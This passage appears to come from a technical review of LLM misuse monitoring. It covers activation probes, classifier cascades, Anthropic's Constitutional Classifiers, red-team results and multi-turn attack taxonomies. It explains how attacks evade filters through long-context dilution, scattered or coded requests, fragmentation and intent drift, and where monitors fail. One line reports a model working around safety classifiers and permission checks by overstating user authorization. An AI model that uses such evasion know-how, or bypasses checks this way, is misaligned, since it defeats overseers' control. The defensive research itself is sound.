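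The maximum probe with 20 heads caught every long attack and flagged just 1.1% of ordinary short prompts, but it also flagged 82% of harmless long ones. A filter like that would be useless to a programmer who uploads a large codebase. The probe's design may have added to these false positives, because it sums the highest score from each head, and those scores can come from different parts of the prompt. An odd line in one file and another 300,000 tokens later could together push the total over the threshold.

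The 82% figure doesn't apply to every maximum probe, since a version with ten heads flagged 8%. Results for these designs also varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting values. The researchers trained 100 versions of each design and kept the one that did best on short validation prompts, which did not show how it would behave on long ones.

Averaging over ten tokens reduces the effect of a single unusual token. In the earlier example, a harmless token that scores 5 would trigger a maximum probe. With equal weights and nine neighbors that each score −1, the average is (5 − 9) / 10 = −0.4, below the threshold. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 1.2% of harmless long ones, a far smaller rise than independent errors would produce. Most ordinary code must therefore score well below the probe's threshold.

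The running-average probe shows the same tradeoff across turns. It missed only 5% of multi-turn attacks, by far the lowest miss rate in the table, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations, so it hardly distinguished escalating attacks from long discussions of security.

Training on long text is another way to deal with dilution. The attention probe trained this way had a slightly lower overall error than the selected probe (2.4% against 2.6%, on a measure that weights false alarms heavily), but training took 22 times the resources. The activations for a million-token prompt take up so much memory that the researchers couldn't load the full set at once and had to write software to move the data in and out. Ronchetti's long examples required far fewer resources because his prompts were much shorter.

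A 22-fold increase may well be acceptable for a probe that a company trains once and runs on millions of conversations, but it matters more when researchers want to compare many designs. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve found a form of maximum pooling by itself. The resulting probe missed 5% of long attacks and 32% of multi-turn ones. Its training examples were short, but the search scored candidates partly on long prompts, so its success on long text doesn't come from short text alone.

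### Sending the uncertain cases to a language model

An operator doesn't have to choose between a probe and a language model. In a cascade, a cheap filter checks everything and an expensive one checks only what the first leaves uncertain. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds, a low one and a high one, and treats a prompt with probe score p as follows:

- p at or below the low threshold: let it through;
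- p between the thresholds: ask the language model;
- p at or above the high threshold: flag it.

Combining the selected probe with Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, because the two make different mistakes. The combination could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, since the probe had been right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. The paper is inconsistent about the share of prompts that the best version sends to Flash, giving 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

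The share of prompts sent on to the language model can also understate the cost of monitoring long conversations. The model has to read 900 times as much text for a 900,000-token prompt as for a 1,000-token one. If the probe is uncertain mainly about long prompts, a small share of the traffic could account for most of the cost.

A cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. When dilution lowers an attack's score to that of harmless text, the prompt falls below the low threshold and the cascade never sends it to the language model. An averaging probe would therefore be a poor first stage for long conversations, even with an excellent language model as the second stage. Kramár and colleagues report the cascade's accuracy as a single weighted error, so it isn't clear how many of the missed multi-turn attacks Flash would have caught.

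OpenAI also uses a cascade to monitor its own internal agents, as described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. This cascade looks for misbehavior by the model rather than misuse by a customer, but it also starts with the check that uses the fewest resources.

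### Attacks that adapt

The filters are still not secure against someone trying to get past them. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model disguise the short attacks, the selected probe missed 42% of them, up from 9% when they were undisguised. Flash missed 21% of the disguised attacks and Pro missed 34%. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes approach in response to the defense. They cite work arguing that this weakness may be impossible to fix.

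The researchers also tested whether an automated attacker improves with practice. It made up to ten attempts at each request and learned after each one whether it had got past the filter and obtained a harmful answer. This worked no better than ten separate first attempts without feedback. First attempts succeeded about 20% of the time. If every request were equally hard, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 89% of the time. The real figure is lower because some requests are much harder than others, and extra attempts don't help when the attack never works.

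In this test, persistence helped because it gave the attacker more chances, and the feedback added nothing. A skilled person might learn more from each failure than this attacker did. Either way, a defense that judges each prompt on its own gives the attacker a new chance every time, which is a good reason to combine it with measures that act on the user's account.

### Following a session token by token

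Google's selected probe gives one verdict on a whole prompt. In a long working session, an operator would rather know which part is harmful, so that the system can stop only that part. Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) describe a probe designed for this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. It reads the activations of the company's model Beam.

The probe keeps a small memory of 128 numbers throughout the session. At each token, it replaces part of the memory with new information and produces a new score. The running-average probe in Google's test always replaces half of its memory, but this probe uses a learned gate to control how much it replaces. Its score can therefore rise when a harmful request arrives and fall again when the model refuses it.

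Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on 52,000 sessions, half of them longer than 18,600 tokens and the longest about 221,000. Google used about 3,200 training examples. A language model divided each session into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labeled each passage harmful or harmless. Compared with probes trained on these labels, probes trained with one label per session were slightly better at recognizing that a session contained harm but far worse at locating it within the session.

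The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. In the test, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. With a stricter limit of 1%, the probe caught 65% and Kimi K3 caught 28%. The probe's main advantage is in locating the harm, since the two were much closer when the task was to flag a harmful session at any point (94.1% and 92.6% with the 5% limit).

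It raised false alarms far more often in sessions that contained some harm, flagging 21% of the harmless passages in those sessions, compared with 0.8% of the passages in entirely harmless ones. The researchers read some of the flagged passages from harmful sessions, and many seemed to contain harm that the labeling model had missed. All these error rates measure agreement with that model's labels, which are imperfect.

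In 28% of the harmful test sessions, the first alert came only after the first harmful passage, and in another 6% there was no alert. A late alert may still prevent the most damaging step of a long attack.

The probes and the language models both became less accurate as more text came before a passage, although the new probe remained the most accurate throughout. Only 29 sessions had harmful or harmless passages after 128,000 tokens or more, and late passages differed in content from early ones, so the decline can't be attributed to length alone.

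The probe's false-alarm results are more encouraging. It flagged 18 (0.56%) of 3,217 harmless sessions between programmers and coding agents, some of them longer than a million tokens. An attention probe that pooled the whole session flagged 1.6%. The language models flagged less than 0.1%, but they judged each session as a whole, while the probe could raise a false alarm at every token. On harmless sessions from deployment data, which made up about half of the main test set, the probe flagged 6.9%, so its low rate on coding sessions may not hold elsewhere.

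The attention probe in this comparison resembles the ordinary attention probe in Google's test. It lacks the selected probe's ten-token windows, so the results don't show which company's best design is better. The two probes also read different models and were trained on very different amounts of data.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Blocking every attack that the probe flagged by the end of the reply would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had never faced the probe and had no reason to avoid it, yet at least one recorded attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. The replay shows that the probe adds protection against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but does not address the problem that Google's researchers could not solve.

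Running the probe adds little overhead. With the probe on a separate processor and 64 people using the system at once, Beam produced text 0.6% more slowly. When the probe shared a processor with the model, the slowdown was 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Activation monitors may become more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's interpretability team expects monitors that read only a model's text to catch less as a result, and considers it more urgent to develop activation monitors (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its concern here is models that misbehave on their own. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough as a primary line of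 defense. Their task is more open-ended than that of Google's probes, which make one yes-or-no classification that researchers can check against labeled attacks.

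## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its main filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, published in January 2025, judged the user's input and the model's reply separately. By January 2026, Anthropic had replaced it with a system that judges the two together, after testers found ways to hide harm that separate checks missed. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used the approach against cyberattacks, where sessions can run to hundreds of steps.

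### Two filters trained from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. The published example on chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, and blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues gave such rules to a language model trained only to be helpful, which wrote requests in every category along with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers varied these examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model invent new attacks, including long ones and ones with several turns. A company that trains a filter this way can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples.

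The input filter checked the user's messages, and the output filter checked the reply as the model wrote it. Because the output filter didn't have the user's question, it could have missed a coded reply. It therefore depended on the input filter, which the researchers trained to block any request that tried to set up a code or asked for a reply that would make sense only alongside the question.

Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak in an early prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get answers to ten harmful questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying (90% interval: 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail that a model without filters would give. One apparent success came from a software error, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged the reply.

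The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers built a second version on a smaller model and tested it automatically. The system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14% without the filters. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. This version, with its modest refusal rate, did not undergo the thousands of hours of human testing that the prototype did. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws, had found one universal jailbreak for the first-generation classifiers.

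### The gap between the filters

Further testing by Cunningham and colleagues exposed two weaknesses. First, an attacker can split a harmful request into pieces, scatter them through a longer harmless text, and have the model put them together. Reading the input in chunks, which helped LongGuard's guards, would not help here because no single piece is harmful by itself. Second, the model can reply in code, using innocent words in place of sensitive ones, with the key to the code in the question.

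Such disguises also make the model's answers worse, because the model has to work with the scattered or coded text. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack of this general type and 32% under another. The researchers worry about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

### Reading the question and the reply together

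The exchange classifier that replaced the two filters first checks the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, along with the conversation so far. This makes it easier to recognize a scattered request once the model starts to assemble the pieces in its reply, or a coded reply when the earlier text defines the code. The classifier stores its earlier computations, so it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

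The change required no special training. Cunningham and colleagues ran their existing input filter on the reply as well as the prompt. In red-teaming, where people attack a system to find its flaws, the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by more than half. The added context may not explain the whole improvement, because two other things changed as well. The exchange classifier was a larger model than the output filter it replaced, and it guarded Claude Opus 4 instead of Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers expect the change in the guarded model to matter little, because in earlier tests the filter largely determined how well the whole system resisted attack. The classifier's size could matter more, since a larger model may judge replies better whether or not it sees the question.

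The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run than the separate filters. The next version was therefore a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first, about a third as expensive as the second, checked everything and passed on about 10%. If the second costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Most of the money still went on screening harmless traffic, which an activation probe can do almost for free.

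In the production system, a probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the verdict depends on both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe's score still counts alongside the text classifier's because the two tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers, the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier let far fewer attacks through than using either alone. The production system needs 3.5% of the extra computation that the separate filters needed.

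### Judging an unfinished reply

The probe scores a reply at every token, but each of its training examples has a single label for the whole exchange. If two replies open with the same harmless sentence and only the first goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training treats every token of the first reply as harmful and every token of the second as harmless. The probe's best prediction for the shared opening is then a 50% probability of harm, even though the opening is harmless. Sharma and colleagues had trained their output filter this way, so its score predicted whether the complete reply would be harmful.

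Cunningham and colleagues wanted a probe that reacts when the harm arrives, and they changed the training in two ways. First, they averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, much as Google's selected probe does over ten. If z(t) is the raw score at token t, the average is

m(t) = (z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)) / 16.

Second, they weighted the probe's error at each token by how harmful the probe currently rated that point in the text. In an exchange of T tokens, the weight is

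w(t) = exp(m(t)) / (exp(m(16)) + … + exp(m(T))).

If m is −4 in the harmless opening and 3 in the dangerous part, a token in the dangerous part counts about 1,100 (e^7) times as much as one in the opening. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In an exchange labeled harmless, the same weights put nearly all the penalty on the most suspicious moment, which is most likely to cause a false alarm. This weighting suits a live filter, because a single flag blocks everything after it.

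Each change lowered the share of attacks that got through, and combining them lowered it most. In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. The best version, which reads activations from every layer of the model, let through about 1.4% of the recorded attacks. It flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did, but that is acceptable for a first stage.

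### Twenty-one vulnerabilities in 1.7 million queries

Anthropic had outside red-teamers attack all four designs, trying to get eight harmful questions answered. The researchers counted a serious vulnerability when a single strategy got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The fourth column of the table gives exact 95% Poisson intervals for the counts.

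| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 0.050% |

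These intervals treat vulnerabilities as rare, independent events. If a test of a given size turns up λ of them on average, the chance of finding exactly k is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!.

Testing found one vulnerability in the production system, so k is 1. If λ were 5.57, a test would find at most one vulnerability only 2.5% of the time. If λ were 0.025, it would find at least one only 2.5% of the time. Dividing these two values of λ by 198,000 queries gives a range of 0.1 to 28 vulnerabilities per million queries.

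All four intervals overlap. Even if the production system were as easy to break as the separate filters, the separate filters would account for at least 13 of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The evidence for reading whole exchanges is stronger when the three systems that do so are combined. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a difference this large in their favor would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The counts are therefore moderate evidence that exchange classifiers resist attack better than separate filters, but almost no evidence about which of the three versions is strongest.

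The campaigns also differed in ways that the intervals don't reflect. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, shifted the reward money toward universal attacks, and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria. Discovery times are also hard to compare. The production system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery on any other system, but the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single one.

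Participants found four strategies that got answers to all eight questions despite the separate filters, after an average of 27 hours of work, and one that did so against the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none that got all eight answers in comparable detail from the two later systems. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that it had defeated Constitutional Classifiers with a fully automated attack. UK AISI recommends that developers also monitor for suspicious patterns across many interactions and not rely on filters that judge one interaction at a time.

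Anthropic presents the production system's 0.05% refusal rate for harmless users as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the separate filters in the table, a later implementation of the first-generation design, refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the drop therefore came before Anthropic introduced filters that evaluate whole exchanges. If refusals were independent, lowering the rate per turn from 0.38% to 0.05% would still cut the share of harmless 50-turn conversations interrupted from 17% to 2.5%.

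### Conversations beyond 20,000 tokens

Cunningham and colleagues don't break these results down by number of turns. For their analysis of the probe, they also cut every conversation at 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words. Many of the guard models in LongGuard had lost most of their recall by roughly that length, so dilution could show up within the limit, but only if a good share of the attacks came close to it, and the researchers don't report how many did. Their results therefore don't show whether the system holds up in very long conversations.

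The design gives some grounds for optimism. The probe's running average soon forgets old text, which should protect it from the dilution that defeated Google's averaging probe. The text classifier in the second stage is more exposed, because it is a language model that reads the conversation much as LongGuard's guards do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system blocks an exchange when the final score is above 0. A harmful request scores 2 on the probe and 3 on the classifier, for a final score of 2.45. If a long harmless history lowers the classifier's score to −3, the final score becomes

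0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25,

and the request gets through, although the probe's verdict hasn't changed.

A running average can also raise many false alarms in long conversations, as it did in Google's test. In Anthropic's system, a flag from the first stage only sends the exchange to the second, so these errors might mainly make the system more expensive to run.

### Long sessions on Claude Fable 5

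Better evidence on length comes from cybersecurity. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners, and as Claude Fable 5, for the public and with much stricter filters. Anthropic said that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex. A failed filter would therefore help an attacker most in long sessions.

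Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a cyber filter with the same two stages as the production system. Anthropic weighted the training data toward long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

In one test, the model tried to build exploits for known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each session could last up to 300 turns, where a turn is a step by the agent, usually without a new message from a user. Fable's filters flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after 27 turns on average. The filters clearly can detect misuse well into a session, but the result is weaker evidence of how sensitive they are at any given turn. A filter with only a 1-in-27 chance of flagging each turn would also take 27 turns on average, and it would flag 98% of sessions that lasted 100 turns. Anthropic doesn't report how far the model had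 got when it was flagged, so the earlier turns may have been harmless preparation or may have included work that the filters should have stopped.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get a guarded model to complete a short cyber task, and it could go back or start again after a block. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but on only 5% against Fable 5. The 5% figure reflects Fable's trained refusals as well as its filters.

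Long tasks can be harder to get past a filter than single questions. UK AISI's testers developed a jailbreak within a few hours that got Fable 5 to answer single harmful cyber questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several malicious steps in a row, but they could not reliably get a complete long task. This may be partly because every step gives the filter another chance to catch the attack. If each disguised step has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, a 30-step task gets through only 4% of the time. UK AISI called its findings interim and warned against using the time spent as a measure of the safeguards' strength.

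Another outside tester, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware from a model with similar filters and failed. It found that the filters reacted to risky keywords and also to the broader pattern of an operation, once enough of its pieces had appeared together. A filter that reads each message alone could not detect that pattern.

Bug bounties gave similar results. Participants made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 and none succeeded, which puts the success rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence if the submissions were independent. In a public contest with similar filters on Opus 4.8, roughly 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each limited to one fairly simple task. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block.

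### The dispute of June 2026

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that it was about a jailbreak. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered a separate jailbreak claim, made by a hacker shortly after the launch, which Anthropic also disputed.

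Anthropic showed the report behind the order to Katie Moussouris, a security expert and chief executive of Luta Security, who said she was not paid for her opinion. In her account, which Willison quotes on his blog, the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that blocking it would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

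Anthropic's first statement mentioned a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how a flaw could be exploited. The company reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

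If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. The filter still failed in a narrower sense, because exploit development is on the list Anthropic later published of what the cyber filters should stop. The same task got a different response when the user described it as a repair, so the problem is where to draw the line between defense and attack. Neither account suggests that a long conversation weakened the filter.

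Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted its order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The company also said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that someone probably would.

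The episode also led Anthropic to propose a 0-to-4 scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other factors. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak in this episode would get a 0.

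### The filters on Fable since its return

Fable has separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and for work on building frontier AI models. The cyber classifiers distinguish four kinds of use:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which they should always block;
- high-risk uses that also have a legitimate purpose, such as penetration testing, which they block until Anthropic has better ways to verify who is asking;
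- low-risk uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, many of which they allow;
- harmless uses, such as debugging, which they should allow but sometimes block by mistake.

Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a disguised request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic presents the margin only as a defense against jailbreaks and classification errors, but it might also help with dilution, because a long harmless history would have to lower a harmful request's score further before the filter missed it.

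This margin causes interruptions for users. After Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August 2026, Fable handed conversations to a weaker model over biology about 85% less often in the company's tests. The classifier still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where Anthropic cannot easily separate medical research from weapons research.

While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model itself worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

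Anthropic expects some attacks to succeed, so it combines the classifiers with monitoring after the fact. It now keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a change that it says has hurt it with customers. Investigators can use the stored conversations to connect attempts that a filter evaluated one at a time, which is the kind of monitoring UK AISI recommends.

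## Harm spread over messages that each look harmless

The filters described so far mostly look for a harmful passage. Some harmful conversations don't contain one, because no message in them would look wrong by itself. Mishra and colleagues call this problem conversational risk accumulation. They distinguish five kinds of attack, each of which exploits something that a filter judging one turn at a time doesn't track:

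- Fragmentation splits a forbidden request into narrow questions with acceptable answers. The filter never puts the answers together.
- Behavioral conditioning wears down the model's refusals. The user keeps reframing a restricted request and rewards partial help, while the filter keeps no record of how the model's willingness has changed.
- Aggregation leakage collects harmless facts about a person or organization until they form a sensitive profile. The filter checks each disclosure separately.
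- Intent drift moves from a routine task to a prohibited one in small steps. The filter doesn't compare the current goal with the original one.
- Context poisoning plants misleading text in the history, such as an invented policy. Later replies rely on it because the system trusts earlier messages.

The researchers present this list as a starting point and haven't yet tested whether different people would sort the same conversations the same way. Fragmentation resembles the scattered requests that led Anthropic to adopt exchange classifiers, but the pieces arrive over many turns instead of in one prompt.

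### The formal condition

Let g(i) be the score that a filter gives turn i by itself, and τ the threshold at which it acts. Let G(i) be a score that also takes the earlier turns into account, with its own threshold θ. A conversation of n turns meets the definition if it is harmful as a whole and

max(g(1), …, g(n)) < τ, while max(G(1), …, G(n)) ≥ θ.

Many multi-turn attacks include messages that are openly harmful on their own. The simulated users in Salmani and Lewis's experiment sent many openly unsafe messages, and Google's test conversations ended in openly malicious requests, so a good filter could have caught these messages by checking each one separately.

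The definition only requires that some suitable G exists, so a score that flags every conversation would satisfy it. A useful G must also stay below θ in harmless conversations of similar length and topic, which is much harder.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with web search eight questions about a private person, and each answer adds one fact. The single-turn scores in the table are invented, as are the facts and their sensitivity ratings. The accumulated score is calculated from those facts and ratings using a formula from the paper.

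| Turn | New fact | Score of the turn alone | Accumulated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full name | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Employer | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Town | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 4 | Working hours | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 5 | Neighborhood | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 6 | Appearance of the house | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 7 | Park opposite the house | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 8 | Street | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A turn-level filter with a threshold of 0.5 allows all eight turns. The accumulated score rises above 0.20, the paper's suggested warning level for this signal, at turn 6, two turns before the user learns the street.

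### Three signals and one score

The accumulated score is one of three signals that Mishra and colleagues track. Their software keeps a list of the people, organizations and places that the model has discussed, with the facts disclosed about each. Every fact has a weight from 0.05 (public) to 0.35 (restricted). For a single person, the score is

(weight disclosed / total possible weight) × (share of facts disclosed)².

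By turn 6, the model has disclosed six of the eight facts, with a combined weight of 0.60 out of 1.15, so the score is (0.60 / 1.15) × (6/8)² ≈ 0.29. Squaring the share of facts disclosed makes the score rise faster as the profile nears completion.

When a conversation involves several people, the software adds up the disclosed amounts and divides by the total possible weight for everyone. If this conversation also mentioned nine other people in passing, the score at turn 8 would fall from 1.00 to about 0.10, and the software would never give the warning. The same dilution weakened the guard models in LongGuard.

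Another signal, semantic drift, measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic. It compares numerical summaries of the two texts and runs from 0 (same meaning) to 2 (opposite). The third signal, the compliance gradient, is the trend in the model's refusals over the last six turns, and it rises as refusals become rarer. After rescaling drift and the compliance gradient to between 0 and 1, the software combines all three:

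0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × compliance gradient.

In the example, the user stays on one subject, so drift might be 0.1 after rescaling. The chatbot never refuses, so its trend is flat, which rescales to 0.5. The combined score is 0.27 at turn 6, 0.37 at turn 7 and 0.59 at turn 8. The suggested warning level is 0.45, so the warning comes only at turn 8, when the user already has the street. Here, combining one strong signal with two weak ones delays detection.

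### Why an average of turn scores can't work

A simpler approach is to score each turn separately and average the results. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that this can't flag a conversation in which every turn falls below the threshold, because an average is never higher than the highest score in it. If every turn scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, the average is still 0.5 after twenty turns. Taking the maximum has the same problem.

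Corll's alternative raises a conversation's score when suspicious turns recur. It starts with the highest turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that contain a suspicious phrase. It adds more points when the conversation contains several kinds of suspicious phrase, when turn scores rise, and when nearly identical requests appear in a row. Four turns that each score 0.5 now produce a total of 0.95, and the system blocks the conversation.

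In a test, this formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). It caught none of the attacks in two other collections, which escalate in innocent language. Corll excludes those from the results because the system only detects set phrases. If every turn scores zero, no formula for combining the scores can reveal the attack. The formula also becomes less effective as a conversation gets longer. If 36 harmless turns follow the four suspicious ones, the share of suspicious turns drops to 10% and the score to 0.545, below the threshold.

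Adding up the scores of individual messages helps when each one is slightly suspicious, but if the messages are innocent on their own, the filter has to consider their content together.

### Results on artificial conversations

To test their signals, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 conversations of eight turns each. Half were attacks by fragmentation, conditioning or aggregation, and half were harmless counterparts on the same topics. They also trained CRA-Net, a neural network with only about 52,000 parameters. Its inputs for each turn are the three signals and five other numbers, including the length of the reply and an estimate of whether the model refused.

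They report AUROC, the ranking measure used in Ronchetti's audit. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means that every harmless conversation scores above every attack. The last column of the table comes from a separate test that mixed ordinary chats with three-turn attacks from CoSafe, an older dataset.

| Detector | Artificial conversations | Same, reworded | CoSafe attacks and ordinary chats |
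|---|---|---|---|
| Simple combination of the three signals | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net, trained to ignore the kind of attack | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole conversation | 1.000 | 1.000 | not tested |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | not tested | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | not tested | 0.992 | 0.997 |

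(The guard models' scores on reworded conversations come from a larger set that includes two more kinds of attack.)

The simple combination was close to guessing overall. It ranked fragmentation and conditioning attacks almost perfectly but scored only 0.159 on aggregation, the kind of attack in the address example. The harmless twins of the aggregation attacks were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and contained more real names and places than the attacks on fictional people. The software counted each name and place as a disclosure, so the harmless biographies looked more dangerous than attempts to profile a private person.

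CRA-Net's near-perfect score of 0.993 fell to 0.829 when GPT-4o-mini reworded the conversations, which came from a small set of templates. The model had evidently learned some of the wording. The variant trained to ignore which kind of attack was used stayed steady at 0.919.

Neither version could reliably recognize a kind of attack missing from its training data, which matters because real attackers can use kinds that developers haven't thought of. When the researchers trained CRA-Net on the other two kinds, it scored 0.447 on fragmentation and 0.000 on aggregation. With four kinds in training and reworded text, it scored only 0.339 on fragmentation and 0.418 on aggregation.

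A filter can rank attacks well and still lack a usable threshold. CRA-Net's ranking scored 0.919 on the CoSafe attacks, but with a threshold chosen on artificial data, it caught only 20.7% of them while flagging 1.8% of ordinary chats. Catching 90% of the attacks would have meant flagging 16% of ordinary chats.

The variant was very sensitive to its threshold, flagging all of 1,000 ordinary conversations at 0.476 and none at 0.492. The paper recommends the higher threshold for deployment and reports that it caught every attack in the artificial test. But the researchers picked that threshold using the same 1,000 conversations, so the zero false alarms are not an independent result. They also list a catch rate of only 90% at the lower threshold, which can't be right, since lowering a threshold never catches fewer attacks in the same test.

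### The dataset that turn counts could solve

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) built 1,400 three-turn conversations for *CoSafe*, in which the last question refers back to something mentioned earlier. A later public collection based on this work has 1,800 conversations, 750 labeled as gradual attacks and 1,050 as controls. Mishra and colleagues found that every attack had three turns and every control had one. A program that counts turns and ignores the text therefore gets a perfect AUROC of 1.0, so a high score on this collection doesn't necessarily show that a filter can detect gradual attacks.

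The simple combination of signals scored 0.9999 on this collection. Many of the controls were direct attacks, so the test also didn't measure whether a detector could tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini, which read the text, scored only 0.659, probably because it found harm in both groups. When the researchers compared the same 750 attacks with 132 ordinary three-turn chats, the simple combination's score fell to 0.083. People change the subject in ordinary chats, which raises the drift signal, while the attacks stay on topic.

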